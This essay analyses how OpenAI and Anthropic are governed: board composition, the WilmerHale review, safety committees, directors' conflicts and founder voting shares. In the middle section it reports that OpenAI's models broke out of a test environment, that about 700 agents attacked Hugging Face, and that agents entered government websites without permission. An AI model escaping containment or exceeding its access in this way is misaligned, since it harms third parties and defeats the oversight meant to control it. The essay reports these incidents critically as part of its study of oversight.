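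The directors could have held out and accepted a much smaller OpenAI. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Campbell later said that large amounts of computing power were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reports. But if the researchers had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept their authority but lost most of the work they were supposed to oversee.

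On balance, any board that dismissed Altman that month would have faced a revolt, because a share sale was pending and Microsoft could hire the staff. A board with a committed successor and a prepared explanation might have survived it. These directors had neither, and OpenAI's structure alone does not explain why.

### The WilmerHale review

The promised investigation began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI, the lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The company published a summary in March 2024 and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

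WilmerHale found that the former directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm attributed their decision to a loss of trust in Altman, not to worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances or what it had told investors. It also concluded that the November announcement had accurately described the directors' reasons.

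WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive whom it has no obligation to dismiss. The summary contains no finding on whether this decision was reasonable or whether Altman had misled the directors. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that it also left out what had caused the loss of trust.

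According to Farrow and Marantz, the inquiry produced no written report, only oral briefings to Taylor and Summers. Six people close to the inquiry told them that its design limited transparency. Investigators reportedly did not contact some key figures at first, and seemed to look more for clear criminality than for the dishonesty the old board had alleged. OpenAI says the committee gave the lawyers the resources and authority for a comprehensive review. Without a written report, outsiders cannot judge which description is fairer.

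The committee's position is another reason for caution, because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he was unfit would have reopened the crisis. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. She testified that Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis, and she recalled Taylor himself raising his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. The objection is weaker for Summers, whom Altman accepted reluctantly. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, but that he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

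Someone had to commission the review, and OpenAI had no shareholders to do it. But the new board could have made the conclusions easier to trust by letting the departing directors choose one member of the committee, or by publishing a full report with employees' names removed.

Toner agrees with part of what WilmerHale found. In December 2023 she said that the dismissal concerned trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). The review criticised the directors for moving too fast, but she described a decision that had taken years to reach. Two months after the summary appeared, Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", until all four directors concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Both descriptions could be accurate, since directors can doubt someone for years and still investigate too little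 before they act.

McCauley's testimony makes it harder to separate the board's distrust of Altman from concerns about safety. Heath reports that she confirmed six incidents that contributed to the decision. Three concerned what Altman had said, or failed to say, about safety reviews of OpenAI's models, and a fourth was his delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board. The directors relied on Altman to tell them whether the company had done its safety checks, and they no longer believed him, though they may not have thought any particular model was dangerous. WilmerHale's statement that product safety did not motivate the dismissal is therefore consistent with McCauley's account only in a narrow sense, and it does not show that the safety reviews were sound.

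## OpenAI since 2023: two boards with nearly the same members

The board that took over OpenAI in November 2023 had three members, none of whom worked there. It commissioned the WilmerHale review, reappointed Sam Altman as a director in March 2024 and kept recruiting directors. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised into two bodies, each with its own board. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation's board now has eleven members, and nine of them make up the whole board of the company it is meant to oversee.

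### Who sits on the two boards

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy staff at two advocacy groups, listed ten OpenAI Foundation directors in September 2026. The Foundation added an eleventh, Paul Christiano, that month.

| Foundation director | Joined | Main occupation | Role on the Group's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
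| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots for businesses | Chair (he also chairs the Foundation) |
| Sam Altman | March 2024 (rejoined) | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director, and the only executive |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former Sony executive | Director |
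| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer without a vote |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Head of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Director |
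| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | Observer without a vote |

Two other directors who joined after the crisis have since left. Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, after the publication of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Fidji Simo, who joined in March 2024 while running the grocery delivery company Instacart, became an OpenAI executive in 2025 and is no longer a director. Microsoft had an observer on the board for some months but gave up the seat in July 2024.

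Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, lost his board seat in November 2023 and has not sat on either board since, although his power inside the company has grown. According to Syzov's *OpenAI executives are leaving the company* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the product and infrastructure teams now report to him. Brockman attends board meetings only if the directors invite him, while Sam Altman, the other founder who runs OpenAI, has a vote on the board.

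If everyone on the Group's board votes, any five of its eight outside directors can dismiss Altman. In 2023, the outside directors needed an executive's vote to do so. But the staff and investors who reversed his dismissal that year have as much at stake as before. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, employees, former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of the Group's shares when the restructuring closed.

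### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI restructured to make raising money easier. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett as saying that nonprofit status had made it hard to attract capital and pay employees in shares. The old subsidiary capped investors' returns, while the Group issues ordinary shares without a cap. The Foundation received 26% of these shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%.

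The Foundation controls who sits on the Group's board through a separate class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. Its 26% holding would not normally let it choose any directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring, sets out what the Class N shares do. The Foundation's board has the "sole power" to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call that power sole, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes it as non-exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, but they could not choose the replacement. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors.

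Because control and ownership are separate, the Foundation could sell its 26% stake and still choose the Group's whole board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) warns investors that people with no money in the company could then run it according to a charitable mission. For anyone worried about safety, that is arguably an advantage. For now, the Foundation still holds its stake, which Not For Private Gain estimates was worth between $190 billion and $221.5 billion after a funding round in March 2026. The Foundation pays for its grants from that wealth, so even a director who sits only on its board has some reason to want the Group's value to rise.

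The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have challenged the restructuring in court. They agreed not to object in exchange for 20 concessions. Those that concern directors are mainly these:

- On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Most of the Group's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees.
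- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of its safety committee, must have no seat on the Group's board.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

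The first concession goes well beyond the balancing that the law requires of other public benefit corporations. It is also hard for outsiders to monitor, because neither the memorandum nor the Group's charter defines "safety and security". The attorney general can take a dispute to a California court, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree. But under the memorandum, the state gets notice of major changes and cannot veto them. The Foundation's directors may even give up the Class N shares.

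OpenAI met the condition about Foundation-only directors by appointing Christiano and keeping all nine directors who sit on both boards. This was unexpected because the memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI's own page says that a second director would "transition" to this role. Both suggest that someone would give up a seat on the Group's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the condition requires only a certain number of Foundation-only directors, so Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, accepts that he also satisfies California's version, though "just barely".

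### Who decides whether to release a model

Altman, as chief executive, takes the first decision on releasing a powerful model, and a committee of the Foundation can overrule him. The process has three steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own senior staff, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
2. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects this advice. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that means Altman or someone he designates.
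3. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision. It can demand more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

The committee predates the restructuring, and Altman belonged to its first version, in May 2024. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI turned it into a committee of outside directors that September, with authority to delay launches. Its members were Kolter, who chairs it, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Christiano joined them in September 2026. If nobody has left, directors who sit on both boards hold three of the five seats.

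The committee's power depends on whether OpenAI needs its approval before a release or can go ahead unless it objects. In the second case, part-time directors may not know that there is anything to object to. The memorandum promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. Syzov's *OpenAI adds a well-known AI campaigner to its board* (2026) reports that the committee has the final say on releases, but OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, says only that the committee "provides oversight". The framework dates from April 2025, before the Group existed, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

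The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, that it had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. He said that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also held a model back, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that the power is real, since he was under oath and in a position to know. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it can't tell whether the delays harmed OpenAI much. If they lasted only a few days, managers would have had little reason to resist.

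In a more serious case that summer, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, and about 700 of its AI agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several staff decisions in the weeks before the attack that a safety committee might have wanted to review. On 27 June employees linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

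OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The models were still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. The wider approval right might have prevented it if that right covers how staff test models, but whether it does depends on the unpublished contract. The incident is a good reason for a committee to hear about problems during development, before anyone proposes a release.

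OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time it had paused development over safety. The company also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required a pause. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August under stricter rules, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls its first model to reach the Critical level.

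Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns behind the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

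In these public accounts, OpenAI's managers and researchers made the decisions. No public evidence shows that the committee ordered either pause or the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. It may still have played a part. Kolter described how the committee's questions alone can slow a release, and he had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano joined. It is also a good sign if managers stop a model before the directors have to. But the fact that managers chose to wait is little evidence of what happens when they want to go ahead and the committee does not.

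The committee's members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the Group. By September the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Group "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his whole view of the Foundation. The memorandum requires the Group to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff of its own, that is most likely because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on any.

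### Directors' business interests

Ten of the eleven directors do not work for OpenAI, but five of those ten have business connections to it or to its market. The *OpenAI Report Card* and Not For Private Gain list these interests, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit:

| Director | Interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies, including some $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion | Suppliers and partners; OpenAI has discussed buying power from Helion |
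| Taylor | Runs Sierra | Builds products on OpenAI's models |
| D'Angelo | Runs Quora; owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras | Quora is a major customer; Cerebras is a supplier |
| Ogunlesi | Runs Global Infrastructure Partners | Partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| Vélez | Runs Nubank | Customer |
| Vince | Runs BNY | Customer |

The largest known deal is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, which came about two months after OpenAI signed the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls such deals "a pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than the evidence. OpenAI needs a lot of computing power and electricity, and Altman has invested in companies that might provide them. A director's stake doesn't show that OpenAI paid too much or chose the wrong supplier, but it does mean that someone without a stake should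 have judged the terms.

Few of the outside directors' interests would disqualify them as independent under Nasdaq's fixed limits. Under the 5% limit on payments, a director's company could buy up to $1 billion of services a year from a Group with $20 billion in revenue, however much that company relied on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Cerebras shares would not count unless he controlled or helped to run Cerebras. Interests outside the fixed limits would matter only under the general clause about independent judgement.

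Under a similar clause in the memorandum, an independent director must not be an employee and must have no relationship that, in the opinion of the Group's board, "could compromise their judgment". "Could" is stricter than Nasdaq's "would interfere", but the board has considerable freedom in applying it. Only three of the Group's nine directors (Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman) are neither executives nor on the list above. To reach a majority of five, the board must treat at least two of Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince as independent. *Our structure*, which predates the two bankers' arrival, describes all of the directors except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this condition and calls for it to publish the standard it uses.

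A customer's interests differ from management's. Vince might want OpenAI to charge less, and a bank has good reason to dislike unsafe software. But a director whose company builds on OpenAI's models may lose money when a new model is late, which could matter when the board discusses whether to hold one back.

The memorandum requires OpenAI to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but the company has not published the details. Recusal, which Altman and Brockman practised over the proposed Helion deal, works reasonably well for a single contract but less well for strategy. As chief executive, Altman can hardly recuse himself from decisions about how much electricity and how many chips OpenAI will need, and those decisions affect the value of his investments even if he never votes on a purchase.

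Christiano has a different kind of conflict because he also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, but he has criticised the company openly. When he joined the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

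Several public bodies are investigating OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that the House Oversight Committee has opened an inquiry and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. California's attorney general has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and is looking into the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and consumer protection. The House inquiry and the request to the SEC are the most relevant to conflicts of interest.

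### Whether the overlap defeats the nonprofit's control

Critics say the Foundation cannot supervise the Group because the same people would have to supervise themselves. Suppose the Group's directors approve a contract that brings in revenue but does little for the mission. If the Foundation's board then reviews that contract, nine of its eleven members are judging their own decision. They also choose who sits on the Group's board, so they can reappoint themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was better than earlier plans that would have left the nonprofit to make grants. In 2025, Not For Private Gain called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

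OpenAI argues that separate boards would produce "fragmented governance", and that the mission and the business should advance together. Its *Built to benefit everyone* calls its own arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". OpenAI's history gives this argument some force. The board of 2023 knew too little about the business and was unprepared for the consequences of dismissing Altman. Directors who approve the Group's budgets and contracts should know much more. The new board also has far more experience of running large organisations, and it includes only one executive, down from three in 2023. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Taylor welcomed Vélez and Vince as leaders whose experience would help as OpenAI serves more businesses.

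But a director doesn't need a vote on the Group's board to be well informed. The memorandum entitles Kolter, as chair of the safety committee, to attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees and to receive the information its directors regularly get. Other Foundation directors could have the same right. OpenAI's argument supports giving the Foundation access to the Group's meetings and information, and perhaps some overlap between the boards, but it doesn't justify having nine directors on both.

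One way to measure the overlap is to work out when the Foundation's board could reverse a decision of the Group's board without any director changing their mind. Suppose every director votes, and those who sit on both boards vote the same way on each. The Foundation's board can then reverse a decision only if the shared directors who opposed it at the Group, together with the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, form a majority of the Foundation's board.

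| | Directors of the Group | Directors of the Foundation | Most votes a losing side can have at the Group | With Foundation-only directors added | Majority at the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Summers left | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After Vélez and Vince joined | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After Christiano joined | 9 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Before September 2026, the Foundation could not have reversed the Group in this way. Christiano's appointment made it possible, but only if the Group's directors split 5–4 and both Foundation-only directors side with the minority. Foundation-only directors would need six of the eleven seats to overrule a unanimous Group board, and they have two.

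The critics' argument is weaker on safety, because the safety committee can act without the full board. If it has five members and decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need the vote of only one director who sits on both boards to halt a release. Altman has no vote on the committee. Bartlett expected the restructuring to give it a "pretty active role", and the two formal delays suggest it has played one at least occasionally. The full board could presumably weaken the committee or replace its members, but the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

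Because the two boards have nearly the same members, the Foundation provides almost no separate check on OpenAI's ordinary business decisions. As at an ordinary company, the main restraint on the chief executive, Altman, in those decisions is a board on which outsiders outnumber him. They have enough votes to dismiss him, but most of them have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow.

A public listing would change some of this. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and it may list in 2027. On Nasdaq, the Group would probably count as a controlled company because the Foundation elects all of its directors, so it could avoid the exchange's requirement that a majority of directors be independent. The memorandum's own rule would still apply. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would also survive a listing.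 A listed company must normally name the directors it considers independent and disclose large deals in which they have an interest, so outsiders would know much more about this board.

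## Anthropic: founders on the board and a trust that appoints the majority

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders share a special block of votes that normally decides the other three seats. Two of them sit on the board: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair.

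The trust is supposed to give Anthropic a majority of directors who do not owe their seats to the founders or investors. But its appointees held a majority for only 38 days in 2026 before one of them resigned, and the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

### Who sits in the seven seats

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, used the company's charter to work out who had elected each director before the listing. The last column shows who decides each seat now.

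| Director | Main occupation | Elected before the listing by | Elected now by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Ordinary shareholders | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | Ordinary shareholders | The same |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the venture firm Spark Capital | Investors with preferred shares | The same |
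| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a former Trump White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant since May 2026 | | The trust | The trust |

Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred that it was the trust because the other seats were accounted for.

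Only two of the six sitting directors work for Anthropic. The other four have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive if they all agree, so judged by how many directors are employees, this board looks more independent than OpenAI's was in 2023. But the trust chose only three of the six, so Razavi would have the deciding vote in a dispute between those three and the Amodeis.

Razavi used to owe her seat to investors, but since the listing she has needed the founders' votes to keep it. An investor's partner in that position is a less neutral mediator than the independent directors in the start-ups Ewens and Malenko studied, though Razavi may well vote as she did before.

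The four outsiders also have to organise themselves, because an executive chairs the board. As lead independent director, Hastings speaks for the independent directors and chairs their meetings without management. Those meetings matter more than usual at Anthropic, where the chair is the chief executive's subordinate and his sister. Although she may be freer than other executives to disagree with him in private, the outside directors can hardly count on her to bring them evidence against him, as Ilya Sutskever did against Sam Altman at OpenAI.

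### How the trust gained a majority and lost it

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as an independent body of five people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who had worked on the design, said the trust would at first elect one of the board's five directors and eventually elect three. The post called the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment".

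The charter tied at least one of the trust's later seats to Anthropic raising $6 billion. The company had raised more than twice that by November 2024, but the trust's appointees did not become a majority until 14 April 2026, when the trust chose Narasimhan. The trust had then filled four of the board's seven seats.

Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, resigned on 22 May after two years as one of the trust's directors. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

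If each group had voted together, with a majority of the directors present needed to pass a proposal, the results would have been:

| Situation | Proposal by the trust's three or four directors | Proposal by the Amodeis and Razavi |
|---|---|---|
| Full board, 14 April to 22 May | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, 3–4 |
| Vacant seat, chief executive breaks the tie | Fails, 3–4 | Passes, 4–3 |
| Vacant seat, chief executive has a conflict but stays in the room | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 3–3 |
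| Vacant seat, chief executive has a conflict and leaves | Passes, 3–2 | Fails, 2–3 |

One resignation was thus enough to move the deciding vote from the trust's appointees to Dario Amodei. He could have used it to decide, for example, whether to release a model or sign a large contract. He almost certainly could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, because of the conflict of interest, but he would have kept his job anyway because a tied motion fails.

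There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and directors do not have to vote with whoever appointed them. The trust could also have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, but it still had not done so more than five months later, when Anthropic published its prospectus. The trustees may have been searching carefully for someone to join the board of a company about to list, but they would surely have hurried if they had expected a fight with the founders.

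loops wrote in early October and expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing, so the chief executive's casting vote may not have survived. Without it, a 3–3 split defeats every proposal, whoever makes it. That would protect the trust's directors from being outvoted, but would still leave them unable to act without Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

### The founders' half of the vote

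In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve collective voting control for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They had not had extra votes before. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Held by | Votes | Financial rights |
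|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
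| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders in the voting group are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Through their Class F share, they vote on nearly everything that goes to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, but they have no vote on the trust's four. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that adding the founders' voting power to the trust's power to appoint directors, as if both were shares of one vote, would misdescribe them.

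The founders' votes are largely unrelated to how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. The company's fund for public benefit holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, or roughly 5% of the total. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. Selling more shares to the public would reduce the founders' 10% ownership but not their 50.1% of the votes.

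The founders would win a shareholder vote even if every Class A vote went against them, because Class A shares carry only 49.9% of the total votes. If holders of 70% of the Class A votes supported a resolution that the founders opposed, they would cast about 35% of the total and lose. According to the prospectus, investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote or of the elections for directors.

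The seven founders decide by majority how to use their share, so any four of them can currently control it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, a resolution supported by 70% of Class A would also get 70% of the founders' votes and pass.

This deals neatly with the kind of dispute that stopped OpenAI's founders from forming a company in 2017. A quarrel among Anthropic's founders cannot block the election of directors, and the seven have a good reason to settle their differences because they could otherwise lose control to the public. A quarrel between the two Amodeis could still disrupt the board's work, since each has a separate vote there.

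A founder can stay in the group after giving away as much as 98% of their shares. The Class F share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Control could become more concentrated before then, because if four of the seven founders left the group, any two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the vote.

### How others can overrule the trust

The trust's power to choose four directors has an exception. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report on the prospectus, says that one of the four is a "designated" director. If the board's nominating committee refuses to approve the trust's choice for this seat, or the trust's decision to remove the designated director without cause, Anthropic's employees decide by vote. Their Class E shares exist for such limited purposes. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1%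 voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a planned tie-breaker.

The trust therefore has a free choice of only three directors out of seven, the same number that the founders elect. The seventh seat can depend on the staff:

- If the trust proposes a new designated director and the employees vote no, the seat stays empty until the trust finds someone else. The board could meanwhile split 3–3.
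- If the trust tries to remove a designated director who has sided with the founders, and the employees vote to keep that person, the founders' side has a 4–3 majority.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, probably referring to this procedure. It lets employees accept or reject what the trust proposes, but only if the nominating committee asks them to, and it does not let them choose a director of their own. The trust can still remove a designated director for misconduct without an employee vote.

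Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on the nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the company has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on the committee. Having an executive there usually raises the worry that managers will pick their own supervisors. The trust limits how many supervisors she could help to pick, but she also has a say in whether its choice for the seat that could decide a majority goes to a vote of people who work for her.

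If the trust's other appointees held most of the committee's seats, the committee would find it hard to defy the trust, because the trust can replace those three directors freely. So the override is most useful to the founders if they can persuade at least some of the directors the trust chose.

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also overrule the trust by changing its terms without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors and said the required supermajority would grow over time. Some outside critics argued that this power might leave the trust powerless, since the trustees could never safely do anything that most investors disliked.

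Anthropic did not publish the figures. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes an earlier charter in which one route required 85% of the general vote and another required separate majorities of several kinds of shares. The writer was unsure whether this was the failsafe Anthropic had described. In the September 2026 version, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its agreement. Any such power would have to be in the trust's founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

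The founders' new share affects who can reach or block any supermajority that counts the general vote. At a threshold of 85%, the founders alone could block a change to the trust. To pass one, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside investors could no longer dismantle the trust without the founders. This better protects it from the commercial pressure it was set up to resist, but leaves it more exposed to the founders if most investors agree with them.

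### The board's committee on safety

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, Narasimhan and Liddell were the members of the board's committee on safety and risk. Neither has a background in AI research. But Narasimhan runs a company that must decide whether drugs are safe enough to sell, which is closer to deciding whether to release an AI model than most executives' experience. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit on OpenAI's equivalent committee, can question the staff's technical evidence more easily.

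The trust appointed both Narasimhan and Liddell, which is a point in the committee's favour because the founders could not use their votes to remove either of them for objecting to a release.

The trustees do not make such decisions themselves. Popular AI notes that the prospectus expressly gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. Before the listing, however, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes that the purpose was to let the trust stop an action through its directors. With only three of six directors, the trust could not have counted on stopping one.

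### What happens after the founders leave

The founders' share is meant to last only as long as they are involved. After that, the Class A shareholders will decide the elections that the founders decide now. The trust will still elect a majority of the board, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then.

Anthropic has also limited ordinary shareholders' new power. The board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. On a board of seven, each group would have two or three members. An investor trying to replace all the directors outside the trust's control might have to win several elections in a row.

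According to KSL, companies once favoured staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. Anthropic has a particular reason to resist takeovers, because it fears its technology could end up in authoritarian hands. The usual objection to staggered boards is that directors who seldom face election feel less pressure to listen to shareholders. This objection has some force at Anthropic, where shareholders would already choose only a minority of the board.

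The prospectus addresses the possibility that the trust could lose its special share. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a weak protection by themselves, because the new holder could choose most of the directors, and the MPower case showed that directors of a public benefit corporation have wide freedom in balancing its aims.

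### The case for the founders as stewards

Anthropic argues in the prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company because of their concerns about AI and understand the technology better than most investors could. Public shareholders might prefer a faster release or a cheaper safety programme. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to ask for patience in its first years on the market while it burns through billions of dollars.

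Dario Amodei has said that the founders divided the company fairly evenly, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that an even split among seven leaves each with a modest stake. With 10% of the shares between them and no special share, they could have lost every contested vote to a coalition of large funds. Those funds would have elected three directors, and the trust would have been the only protection against shareholders who wanted higher profits.

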